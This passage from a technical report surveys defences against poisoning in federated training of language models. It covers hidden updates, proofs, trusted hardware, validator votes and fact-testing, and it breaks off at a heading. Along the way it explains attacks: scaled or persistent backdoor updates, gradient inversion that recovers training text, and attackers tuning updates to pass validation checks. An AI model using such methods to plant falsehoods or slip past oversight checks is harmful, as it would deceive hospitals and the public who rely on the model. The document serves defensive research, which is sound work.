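A coordinator can check some properties of an update without seeing it, such as its size or the program that produced it, but none of these checks shows that the training text was true. Participants hide their updates because an update can reveal the training records, but the coordinator needs to see updates to apply the screening rules that compare them. A federation that hides its updates must therefore give up most of that screening or find a substitute. Most substitutes are slow for large models, and researchers have tested many of them only on small image classifiers.

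### What an update can give away

An update depends on the participant's records, so an attacker can work backwards from it to those records. In a basic attack, the attacker guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce, and changes the guess until that gradient matches the participant's. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that an early method, DLG, recovered part of the training text of BERT, a small language model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a later method, DAGER, recovers up to 128 sentences at once. DAGER fails when the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector that represents each token (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3).

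In a hospital, those sentences could come from clinical notes. An update that results from many training steps on thousands of notes is harder to invert than the gradient of one small batch, so the risk depends on how each participant trains. Combining updates also helps, but only partly. *SOMP* (2026) presents a method for separating texts when an attacker sees only their combined gradients. *Stealing Exact Training Data* describes an attack in which an ordinary participant, without access to the coordinator, reconstructs other participants' text from the combined updates.

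### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clinics, A, B and C, each send a single number, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 118 becomes 18 and −141 becomes 59. Each pair of clinics agrees on a secret number: 37 for A and B, 81 for A and C, and 60 for B and C. The first clinic in each pair adds the secret to its update, and the second subtracts it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) gives this rule for any number of participants. Clinic C has dishonestly multiplied its true update of 3 by ten.

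| Clinic | Update | Mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 37 + 81 → 18 | 22 |
| B | 5 | −37 + 60 → 23 | 28 |
| C | 30 | −81 − 60 → 59 | 89 |
| Sum | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The coordinator receives 22, 28 and 89, adds them and gets 39, the correct sum. It can't infer C's update from the 89, since an update of 3 with a mask of 86 would have produced the same number. The coordinator might notice that 39 is unusually large, but it can't tell who is responsible. It also can't clip C's update or compute a median or Krum score. If it clips the sum, it also shrinks what A and B contributed.

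Real systems do this for every parameter, with much larger numbers. They also need a way to recover missing masks, because if B loses its connection after the others have sent their numbers, the 37 and the 60 no longer cancel.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The participant first sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and then proves that the update's norm is below a bound. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation. The coordinator discards any update whose proof fails, which restores the protection that norm clipping gives when updates are visible.

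Their experiments also show how far a bound helps. In the test on handwritten digits, one attacker among a round's 30 participants planted a backdoor in that round by multiplying its update by 30. Bounding the length of updates stopped this. The team then had one attacker take part in every round while staying within the bound. Its attacks on common images, such as ordinary sevens, succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training, but its attacks on a rare kind of image, sevens written in the European style, reached 50% success after 75 rounds. On a second task, with colour photographs, an attack on a rare target took 500 rounds.

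A false claim in a data void resembles the rare target because few honest participants have data that would correct it. Lycklama and colleagues consider the persistent attack unlikely among phones, since an attacker would have to control more than 1% of them to be selected often enough. But in a small federation, a single organisation takes part in nearly every round.

*EIFFeL* (2021) can check hidden updates with tests other than size limits. With 100 participants and 10% poisoning, training a classifier of handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds per iteration. However, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo point out in *Armadillo* (2025) that each participant's work in EIFFeL grows with the square of the number of participants. Their system avoids this growth and finishes even if some participants try to disrupt it. For an update of about 1,000 numbers, a participant needs 1.1 seconds and sends 166 kilobytes.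 For about 16,000 numbers, it needs 15 seconds and sends 660 kilobytes, roughly ten times the size of the unprotected update. In simulations with 1,000 participants, each sum of the updates took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies.

Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from the scope of their design. If time and data kept growing in proportion to the number of values in an update, an adapter with a million values would take each participant about 15 minutes and 32 megabytes per round. A hospital's server could manage that, but the tested version also needs a committee of 512 participants to unmask the sum, and ten hospitals cannot supply that many. The privacy guarantee depends on the coordinator following the protocol, though it may still try to learn from what it receives. A dishonest participant can still send any update within the permitted size.

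Checking more than size takes a lot of computation because the stronger rules sort and compare values. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a program working on hidden data must always take the longest possible path, since a shortcut would reveal something about the values. Their protocol therefore lets the coordinator see the updates and guards instead against a dishonest coordinator. The coordinator excludes updates that point in an unusual direction and publishes a proof that it applied the agreed rule and averaged the rest correctly. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any update. Creating and checking the proof took minutes at the scale they tested, and the average loss of accuracy stayed below 4%.

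*SLVR* (2025) uses secure multi-party computation to test updates on other participants' validation data while keeping the updates hidden. It compares each updated model's accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This comes closer to checking what a model learns from an update, but only on subjects the validation data cover.

### Checking small groups

The coordinator can also divide participants into groups and learn only each group's sum. With twelve participants in four groups of three, a false contribution makes up a third of its group's average instead of a twelfth of the whole. The coordinator can soon identify the attacker if it shuffles the groups every round and the attacker's group always stands out. A given honest participant shares the attacker's group with probability 2/11, so the chance of this happening three times in a row is about 0.6%. The kidney clinic from the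 earlier example would stand out in the same way.

Shuffling also weakens privacy. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a coordinator can infer individual data from sums over many rounds if it does not choose the groups carefully. Larger groups hide individual data better, but they also dilute a false contribution.

In *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023), participants test one another's updates in combined form. The coordinator blends several updates into a test model, and other participants measure how well it performs on each class of their own data. The coordinator then averages the updates behind the better half of the test models. The version meant for small federations uses one test model for every update, so with ten participants, each tester downloads ten models per round. The researchers tried to reconstruct training images from the blended models and failed, but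 this offers limited reassurance to hospitals that train on text, because newer attacks target combined text gradients. In the main design, the coordinator still sees every update, so blending protects participants only from each other.

### Screening inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The chip can produce a signed report that identifies the software running inside, a process called remote attestation. Participants compare this report with the published code before they send anything. The hardware can then decrypt the updates, run Krum or any other rule on them and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention an earlier system, SEAR, that uses trusted hardware to combine privacy with robust aggregation.

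Trusted hardware adds little computation compared with cryptographic proofs. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) tested two neural networks on three image datasets and found that hardware that protects a whole virtual machine had little effect on running time. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a federated system for agriculture that uses protected virtual machines instead of multi-party computation because of the computing that multi-party computation requires.

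*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's production use of trusted hardware for its Android keyboard. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, which departs from the usual principle that raw data stay on the device. Each upload is tied to a policy that contains the exact program allowed to process it, and a public log lists the policies. A separate group of protected machines releases the decryption keys only to that program.

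For a Japanese language model, the new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used the data from all of them. The old system had used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected machines.

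The system's designers built it for privacy and do not report using it against false claims. But the protected machines hold the training text itself, so an approved program could compare that text with a knowledge graph before training. No coordinator can do this with masked updates. The program would become public, so attackers could study the filter. Operators could still keep a list of suspect claims secret, because the system lets them load some information at run time without publishing it.

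Participants can also use trusted hardware. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL lets the coordinator verify which code ran on a participant's protected machine before accepting the update. This makes it much harder to submit a hand-edited update, but the approved code will still train on whatever files the participant supplies.

In both arrangements, participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to read the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels, which let an observer learn secrets from signs such as timing. A dishonest participant also has physical control of its own machine, so it has more opportunity to attack the hardware than a remote intruder.

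### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The participant commits to its dataset and then proves that running the agreed training program on that dataset produces the submitted model. The coordinator sees neither the data nor the model. Unlike a signed dataset list, the proof also shows that the participant trained on the data it committed to.

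*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced such proofs for adapter training on language models. For one training step on a single example with a 3-billion-parameter model, the commitments took 156 seconds and the rest of the proof took 122 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. The commitments were 136 megabytes, and checking the proof took less than two seconds. If a participant had 500 examples and proved each step separately, one round would take about 39 hours and produce 68 gigabytes of commitments. A hundred rounds would take more than five months.

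Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, think it is impractical to prove every training step at the scale of language models, so they prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses some text, so the trainer can't adjust the model after seeing the test. The trainer then proves how well the committed model predicts the text. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

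In a federation, the coordinator could use this protocol to check whether a participant's local model has started to favour a false claim about a drug, without seeing the model. The coordinator would have to know which claim to test, and the participant would learn what that claim was. Liang and colleagues designed the protocol for one trainer and one auditor, so a federation would also need proof that the masked update came from the committed model.

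### Correct training on a false document

Suppose a hospital follows every rule but trains on the false guideline about kidney patients. Its update is short enough, the approved program ran on its machine, and the proof of training matches its committed dataset. All these checks pass because they test the computation, which was done correctly on data that contained the falsehood. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states that proofs of training generally assume an authenticated dataset, and it excludes attacks in which the model's provider freely chooses or forges the data.

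The proofs still take away some of the attacker's options. A participant that has to prove its training must keep the false text in a committed dataset, where an auditor may find it, instead of just submitting any update it likes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors later request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the result is correct. Once someone has discovered a false article, an auditor could ask each participant to prove whether its dataset contains that text, without revealing the rest of the data. Finding a reworded copy would require a more complex search.

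### Ten organisations or millions of phones

Unlike phones, organisations under contract can show their updates to a coordinator or auditor with a duty of confidentiality, or screen them in trusted hardware that all of them have inspected. Either way, they can still use rules that compare updates. For most small federations this seems better than hiding every update from everyone, particularly because secure aggregation protects small groups poorly. If three laboratories average their updates, each can subtract its own and learn the sum of the other two. Proofs of training are too slow for routine use, but organisations could use them to spot-check a few randomly chosen steps.

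When a company trains a model across millions of phones, the phones' owners have good reason not to show it their updates. Limits on the size of updates work well here because they block the attack that needs only one phone and one round, and with small models they add only seconds of work per phone. Google's approach reduces that work further and makes it possible to inspect the text, provided that users trust the hardware and the people who read the code. Lycklama and colleagues expect that adding random noise to limit what a model memorises would make rare targets harder to poison. The same noise can make the model less accurate and less fair, and a model that memorises less about rare subjects will also learn fewer true facts about them.

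## Can testing the shared model reveal a planted falsehood?

Testing can reveal a planted falsehood if testers ask about the right subject in several ways, but a general accuracy test will almost always miss a single false claim. Testing has an advantage over screening updates because the coordinator can see the finished average even when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. It also doesn't matter whether the claim came from a web page, an intruder or a hand-edited update, since testers judge only what the model has learned.

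Researchers tested the three federated designs described below on classifiers, which sort images or records into fixed categories. The detailed tests of false facts that follow used centrally trained language models.

### From candidate model to decision

Under a validation protocol, the coordinator treats each new average as a candidate and holds it back until it passes. For the ten hospitals in the earlier examples, a round could end like this:

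1. The coordinator averages the updates but does not yet adopt the result as the new shared model.
2. Whoever holds the test questions puts them to the candidate and to the last accepted version.
3. The testers compare the answers subject by subject and, for the most dangerous facts, one by one.
4. They check each change against a threshold that the hospitals agreed before training began.
5. The voters accept or reject the candidate. If they reject it, the hospitals keep the last accepted version and the coordinator looks for the cause.

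It is simple for the coordinator to keep the test questions, but it may know little about kidney patients. The participants know more, but one of them may be the attacker. An outside examiner, such as a medical society, submits no updates, so it has none to defend, but the hospitals would have to pay it and give it access to the model.

Setting the threshold is hard because honest training also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on matching texts, one naming Madrid as the capital of Spain and the other naming Beijing. They gave both copies MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The Madrid copy correctly answered 768 questions that the Beijing copy got wrong, and the Beijing copy correctly answered 724 that the Madrid copy got wrong. Hardly any of these differences can have much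 to do with Spain. One federated round probably changes a model much less, but a rule that rejects a candidate for any newly wrong answer would still stop training constantly. To set a workable threshold, the hospitals need to know how much answers vary in ordinary rounds.

### BaFFLe: a vote on the new model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) derives the threshold from the model's own history. In each round, the coordinator picks ten participants at random as validators and sends them the candidate and a series of earlier accepted versions. For every category, each validator uses its own data to measure how often each version misses that category and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. The validator then calculates how these error rates changed from one version to the next, and votes to reject the candidate if the latest change is unusual compared with the previous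 ones.

The coordinator rejects the candidate if at least q validators vote against it. With n validators, of whom m are dishonest, q has to satisfy

m < q ≤ n − m

If three of ten validators are dishonest, q, the number of votes needed to reject a model, must be at least four, or those three could block sound models on their own. It must be at most seven, or they could save a poisoned model by voting for it. Honest validators also make mistakes when they have too little relevant data. If one of the seven honest validators votes wrongly, q must be five or six.

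Andreina and colleagues tested the vote on two image tasks, with a single attacker who replaced almost the whole model in one round. In one task, the attacker tried to make the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no validator had such pictures. With 20 rounds of history and a quorum of five, the participants caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of the clean ones. When the coordinator tested alone on its own small dataset, it also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models. The participants' varied data therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

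Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. On the second task, which used handwritten characters, validators with ten rounds of history missed every attack, while those with 20 rounds missed none. On the first task, 30 rounds was too many in one setting, and the participants missed 60% of the attacks. A federation would have to find the right length for its own model, and the validators can't vote until enough accepted versions exist. Twenty old versions of a large language model would also be a large download for every validator, though a federation that trains adapters would need to send only the adapters.

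The vote is compatible with secure aggregation because the validators see only averages. But a rejection discards everyone's work for that round and doesn't identify the attacker. Kabir and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons every average can halt training. A hospital that takes part in every round could easily do this, so the others would soon have to find out whose update was responsible.

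### FLShield and FedReview: judging the contributions

FLShield, by Kabir and colleagues, tests the blended models described in the previous section and avoids discarding the whole round. Its validators measure loss, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. For each category, a validator subtracts the test model's loss from the previous shared model's loss, so a negative result means the test model is worse. The coordinator discards unusual reports, averages the rest and ranks the test models by their worst category to find the better half. Ranking by the worst category prevents improvements in other categories from masking damage to one.

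In most tests, 40% of the participants were malicious. One test used loan records divided by US state, and the attackers wanted the model to classify loans in good standing as written off. They succeeded 52.1% of the time without a defence and 2.2% of the time with the version of FLShield meant for small federations. In a test on photographs, the attackers wanted the model to classify cars as trucks. The same version of FLShield cut their success rate from 42.1% to 6.1%, while FLTrust, which relies on the coordinator's own examples, cut it only to 35.3%.

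Dishonest validators could defeat this defence by reporting false results, so the system filters out unusual reports. When Kabir and colleagues switched off this filter, the system recognised only 10% of malicious updates, compared with 100% when it was on. The design assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, and they tested one of the attacks with up to 45%. Because the system keeps only the better half of the updates, a federation with no attackers discards half of its honest contributions in every round.

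For language models, the most useful lesson may be to use loss rather than accuracy. When the team replaced loss with accuracy in each category, 26% of the malicious test models got through, compared with none under loss. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, whereas loss also rises when the model becomes less certain of a correct answer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, have reviewers judge the individual updates. The coordinator chooses reviewers from the participants who did not train in that round. Each reviewer adds every update to the shared model in turn, measures the loss on its own data and ranks the updates. It counts an update as suspicious if

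loss > median + k · spread

where the spread is the median distance of the losses from their own median, and k is normally 1. The coordinator takes the median of the reviewers' counts to decide how many updates to remove, and the reviewers' rankings serve as votes on which ones.

With 20% of the participants malicious, FedReview worked well against attackers who tried to ruin the model. On a dataset of shopping records, the model's accuracy under attack was 83.0% with FedReview, 52.1% with the trimmed mean and 0.35% with plain averaging. With no attack, plain averaging reached 85.5%.

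The threshold is strict enough to exclude honest participants. By definition, half of the losses lie within one spread of the median, so if honest losses scatter evenly on both sides, about a quarter exceed the limit even when nobody is cheating. In the team's tests without attackers, accuracy fell below that of plain averaging on only one of four datasets, by 0.6 percentage points. But the threshold could still exclude a kidney clinic with unusual data from many rounds.

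Honest reviewers are also less certain to hold a majority than the paper suggests. Zheng and colleagues calculate that, with ten reviewers and a fifth of the participants malicious, honest reviewers will equal or outnumber dishonest ones more than 99% of the time. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-five chance of being dishonest, honest reviewers hold an outright majority only about 97% of the time, so attackers would hold half or more of the seats in about three of every 100 rounds. Reviewers also receive every individual update, which exposes the other participants to the reconstruction attacks that secure aggregation is meant to prevent. A federation of three laboratories that all train in every round would have no reviewers.

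### Agreement with private data

All three designs measure how well a model fits the participants' data, which may be wrong. If four of ten hospitals hold the same false article about the kidney drug, an update that teaches the model the claim lowers the loss on their copies, so they may rate it as an improvement. The kidney clinic might be the only validator whose results get worse. In BaFFLe, its single vote would fall short of the quorum; in FLShield, the coordinator might discard its report as unusual; and in FedReview, the other reviewers could outvote it.

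The attacks in these experiments also did broader damage than one false sentence would. Zheng and colleagues assume that poisoned updates raise the loss. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to wreck the model, but the loss may not rise for a false claim that few of the reviewers' records mention. Kabir and colleagues designed FLShield for classification and say that extending it to text generation seems challenging. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of categories, so someone would first have to sort the test questions into subjects, and one false claim could still go unnoticed within a broad subject such as "medicines".

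Validators of a language model don't have to decide everything by vote. A validator that gets a false answer can show the others the question, the answer and the evidence against it. The others can repeat the question and read the sources, whereas they can't check a vote based on private records. A federation could therefore pause a release over one reproducible failure on a critical fact, even if nine of ten validators are satisfied. A dishonest validator could not easily abuse this rule, because the others would see that its evidence was false.

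### Why an overall score hides one claim

In a test the size of MMLU, one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.007 percentage points. That is far too little to notice, and in most cases the test will not contain a question about the planted claim at all. Suppose a model could be tested on N different claims and k of them are planted falsehoods. A randomly chosen question misses all the falsehoods with probability 1 − k/N, so n random questions miss them all with a probability of about

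(1 − k/N)^n

| Possible claims (N) | Planted claims (k) | Random questions (n) | Chance of missing all planted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 61% |

The formula allows questions to be repeated. Testers who never repeat a question do slightly better, but still need 95,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding one false claim among 100,000. They can spread these over many rounds, as long as they use new questions each time. Asking the same 1,000 questions in all 100 rounds leaves the chance of a miss at 99%.

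Reducing N helps most. The hospitals can list the 2,000 facts whose corruption would be most dangerous and ask the model about all of them in each round, but this doesn't protect facts left off the list. They can also use threat intelligence to add claims that hostile groups are already spreading.

The calculation also assumes that one question on the right subject always exposes the falsehood. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of missing the falsehood rises to (1 − d · k/N)^n. An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu shows that d can be low. They trained one copy of the 9-billion-parameter model on documents that put the spleen on its true side, the left, and another on mirrored documents that put it on the right. The second copy preferred the false location in all 12 questions that the researchers wrote about where the spleen is. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two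 of them ask where it is. The falsely trained copy answered both correctly.

Its overall score didn't help detect the falsehood either. The score fell 8.0 points after the additional training, but the truthful copy's score fell 7.8 points, so almost all of the decline came from the extra training itself. In a repeat of the experiment with Spain's capital and different random seeds, one falsely trained copy scored 10.4 points higher than its truthful counterpart because the truthful copy had done unusually badly.

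### When direct answers and decisions disagree

Asking a model about the exact fact that was falsified may not show how the model will use that fact. To measure the difference, Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital. For each of eight models, they trained one copy on text with added true statements about capitals, and another on the same text with false capitals in those statements. Neither copy saw the game during training.

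Each game uses a board of eight cards showing the true capital, the planted false capital and six other cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed program then chooses the card that best fits the answers, so any difference between the cards chosen for the two copies must come from the models' answers. Any two cards should produce different answers to four of the questions, so the program can correct one wrong answer.

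The next table gives the results, in percent, after 1,000 added statements per country. The direct questions compare the probabilities the model gives to the true and false capitals.

| Model and parameters | Direct questions favouring the false capital, after false training | False card chosen, after truthful training | False card chosen, after false training | True card chosen, after truthful training | True card chosen, after false training |
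|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
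| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The direct questions revealed nearly all of the planted facts, but the false capital decided only a minority of games, so a tester who used only the game might conclude that little had happened. After false training, Gemma chose the true card 26.4 percentage points less often but the false card only 10.3 points more often. Most of its additional mistakes were therefore other cities, which a tester who searched only for the planted capital would have missed. A mixture of true and false answers can lead the program to select these other cities.

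For someone approving a model, it is more worrying when a fact passes the direct test but the model's choices in games still shift toward the falsehood. In each of the two smallest models, 15 of 33 facts still passed the direct test after 500 false statements per country. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the larger of the two. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in only about three games for the smallest model and one or two for the larger one.

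This can happen because a right-or-wrong test doesn't measure how close the two answers are. For the passing facts in the smallest model, the true capital went from about 100 million times as likely as the false one, per token, to only about 1.2 times as likely. It was still the more likely answer, so the test recorded a pass. Tian and Rizoiu caution that their data leave it uncertain how much a pass or fail on the direct question improves a prediction of the damage.

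These models were trained centrally on a great deal of false text. In the two smallest, the false statements made up about a fifth of the training text at 500 per country and about a third at 1,000. These results can't be used to estimate how often the same thing would happen in a federation, but averaging makes near ties plausible because it plants a claim gradually. In the simple drug example, where a lone attacker moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance in each round, a right-or-wrong question would show nothing until round 7, while measuring the probabilities would show movement from the first round. BaFFLe's comparison with recent versions might not catch such a steady drift, because each small step soon becomes part of the normal history. Testers should therefore also compare the candidate with a fixed version from before training.

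Retraining a model on the truth may correct its answers without correcting the decisions that depend on them. Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about certain capitals with a false one, then later trained the model on the true statements again. The model then favoured the true capitals in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but it chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A clean model that received the same correction reached 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the model chose correctly in 82.7% of games after correction. The severe failure comes from three runs of one small model, so it may be unusual. Even so, hospitals that retrain a model after finding a falsehood should test how it uses the corrected fact before releasing it.

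### A false story without its number

The questions in the Australian bushfire experiment were closer to what people ask a language model. The researchers asked each trained model 12 questions, requesting summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and two annotators labelled the answers without knowing how each model had been trained. After training on the misleading posts, 15 answers claimed arson arrests. Seven of these were short public briefings, although there were only nine such briefings in total.

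Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the planted number, 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A test that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which one taught the false story. When the training text described "arrests for arson", claims of such arrests appeared in 58.3% of the models' answers if the text gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% if it gave 183. When the text described charges over alleged deliberately lit fires, the claims never appeared, with either number. The false story came from the wording, so a fact-check of the figures alone would have approved text saying police arrested 24 arsonists, when they had charged 24 people.

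The models could also repeat the number less often while still leading to wrong decisions. Over a longer training run, exact mentions of 183 fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3. The team compared each reported number with two limits, as an agency might when deciding how to respond, and wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models had often replaced 183 with 133, which was still above both limits. Wrong decisions also rose with neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts did not cause all of them.

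According to the appendix, these experiments used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, although the main text mentions Qwen3.5. All the results concern one family of claims, and larger models might behave differently.

### Writing better questions

For the kidney drug, a test based on these findings would include several kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is the drug safe for patients with kidney failure? |
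| Reworded | A patient on dialysis asks whether she can take the drug. Reply in one sentence. |
| Open-ended | Write a short leaflet about the drug for a dialysis clinic. |
| Decision | Which of these four treatments would you choose for a patient with kidney failure? |
| Decision after stating the fact | State who must not take the drug, then choose a treatment for this patient. |

A planted falsehood may appear when a question is worded one way and not another. After training on 128 false statements per country, Llama 3.1 gave the false capital in 6 of 12 answers when Tian and Rizoiu asked for the city, and in 11 of 12 when they asked for a sentence. A small Qwen model gave false capitals in 11 of 12 city answers but in none of its sentences. Strict scoring can also miss false answers, as a rule that accepted only the bare name of a city counted just one of Llama's six false city answers.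 Each figure comes from a single training run, but together they are a good reason not to rely on one wording.

The last row of the table reflects another of their findings. When asked for Chile's currency, a poisoned model answered "Chilean peso". When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 questions of this type, the models named a currency or continent belonging to the false capital's country 63 times when they stated the capital first, but only once when they gave just the answer.

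Testers should not put the correct information in the question. When the researchers added an accurate explanation of the police figures, the false claim about arrests disappeared from all 12 answers from the models trained on misleading posts. Because the prompt supplied the right answer, the result is weak evidence of whether the false claim was still in the parameters.

Testers also need to ask open-ended questions repeatedly. In the least affected of the three bushfire runs, the false claim appeared in two of 12 answers. If every further answer had the same one-in-six chance, a tester would need to ask 17 questions on the subject for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once. A neutrally trained model, at its rate of one in 36, would have a 38% chance of making the claim at least once in 17 answers. Seeing the claim once is therefore a reason to ask more questions and compare the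 results with a clean model's to judge whether something is wrong.

Tian and Rizoiu could make that comparison because they had written the false statements and could substitute true ones. They needed it because even training on true statements sometimes damaged a model. One Llama model trained on true statements answered all 12 factual questions correctly but gave no valid answer to any of 768 decision questions. A coordinator can't build the same control because it doesn't know which statements are false. Its closest substitute is to put the same questions to averages computed with and without each participant's update, as described earlier.

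Running all these tests in every round would take a lot of work, mainly because someone has to judge the open-ended answers. The hospitals could automatically measure probabilities for their 2,000 critical facts in each round, using several wordings, and run the leaflet and treatment-decision tests only on versions they intend to release.

### Keeping the questions secret

A participant that knows the test questions can train its update to pass them. It could teach the model to answer the direct question about the drug correctly but still recommend the drug in a leaflet. Andreina and colleagues tested a related attack, in which the attacker adjusted the poisoned model until it passed the BaFFLe check on the attacker's own data. The coordinator alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings. The participants alone missed 11% in one setting and none in the other two. When the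 coordinator and participants tested together, they missed none. These figures come from a small number of attacks on one image task, but they support the idea that an attacker has trouble preparing for data it can't see.

Each hospital could therefore write its own questions and keep them secret. A dishonest hospital might submit questions that treat the false claim as correct, so a second party has to check the answers against independent sources before they count. The coordinator can ask the hospitals to send a hash of each question list in advance, which later shows that nobody wrote a question to fit a particular candidate.

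Using secret test questions gradually exposes them. To show the others a reproducible failure, a validator has to reveal its question, and the hospitals should then replace it. An attacker can also learn from a rejection alone that its latest update went too far, and send a weaker one in the next round. The coordinator can delay its verdicts or announce them for several rounds at once, but honest participants will also wait longer to learn that something is wrong.

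## What does threat intelligence add to these checks?

Members of a federation can use threat intelligence to learn which false claims are circulating and which sites spread them. They can then search their data and question the shared model where a planted claim is most likely. Threat intelligence covers only attackers who have left a trace that somebody noticed. If an employee slips a false claim about the kidney drug into one hospital's files and publishes nothing, no outside report will mention it.

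Most of the evidence comes from studies of chatbots that search the web before they answer. A new article can change these chatbots' answers without changing the model's parameters. The studies are therefore good evidence of which claims are circulating, but only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from training on the same articles.

### From a report to a test question

For allies who train a shared model partly on news articles, the threat monitoring that Lee and colleagues call for could take the form of a monthly review in five steps:

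1. Analysts collect reports on who is spreading false claims, what the claims are, which sites carry them and how they spread.
2. They judge each report, grading its source and its content separately, as in the Admiralty system.
3. They turn the accepted reports into three lists: sites to leave out of new training data, claims to search for in data the participants already hold, and questions to ask the shared model.
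4. They give each entry an expiry date, when someone has to renew or delete it.
5. They send the lists to the people who need them and collect the results of the searches.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example. GDI, a non-profit that rates news sites for their risk of disinformation, found Russian state-aligned sites claiming that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. This had not happened, so mainstream media had not covered it.

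| Part of the entry | The Volnoye claim |
|---|---|
| Actor and channels | Russia's defence ministry made the claim, and the state outlets TASS and Sputnik repeated it |
| Reliability | The ministry did make the statement, but no independent monitor has confirmed it |
| Sites to exclude | Those that present the statement as an established fact |
| Search in local data | The village's name in Russian, Ukrainian and English spellings, near words such as "liberated" |
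| Test question | Who controls Volnoye? |
| Expiry | One month |

The month is only an example, but the test needs some expiry date. If Russian forces later take the village, the expected answer will be wrong and the test will penalise models that answer correctly. Site exclusions also need expiry dates, because a domain can change owners.

A dishonest participant can ignore the first two lists, but the coordinator can still test the newly averaged model with the questions. The questions may also reveal what an existing model, such as Llama 3, learned before the federation adopted it.

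### What a shortlist is worth

In the sampling example from the previous section, testers had 1,000 questions for 100,000 possible claims, one of them planted. If they never repeat a question, they have a 1% chance of asking about the planted one. Suppose intelligence narrows the field to 2,000 claims that include it. Testers who ask about 1,000 different claims from that shortlist have a 50% chance of finding it, assuming the model reveals the planted claim whenever they ask about it.

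The shortlist may not include the planted claim. If the probability that it does is c, the testers' chance of finding the claim is c/2. With c at 10%, they have a 5% chance, five times what random questions would give them. If c is below 2%, they would do better to ignore the intelligence. Keeping back 200 questions for the 98,000 unlisted claims adds little, since the testers would find an unlisted falsehood about 0.2% of the time.

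The hospitals' own list of critical facts is better protection, because it can include the kidney drug even if no analyst has heard of an attack on it.

### The Pravda network

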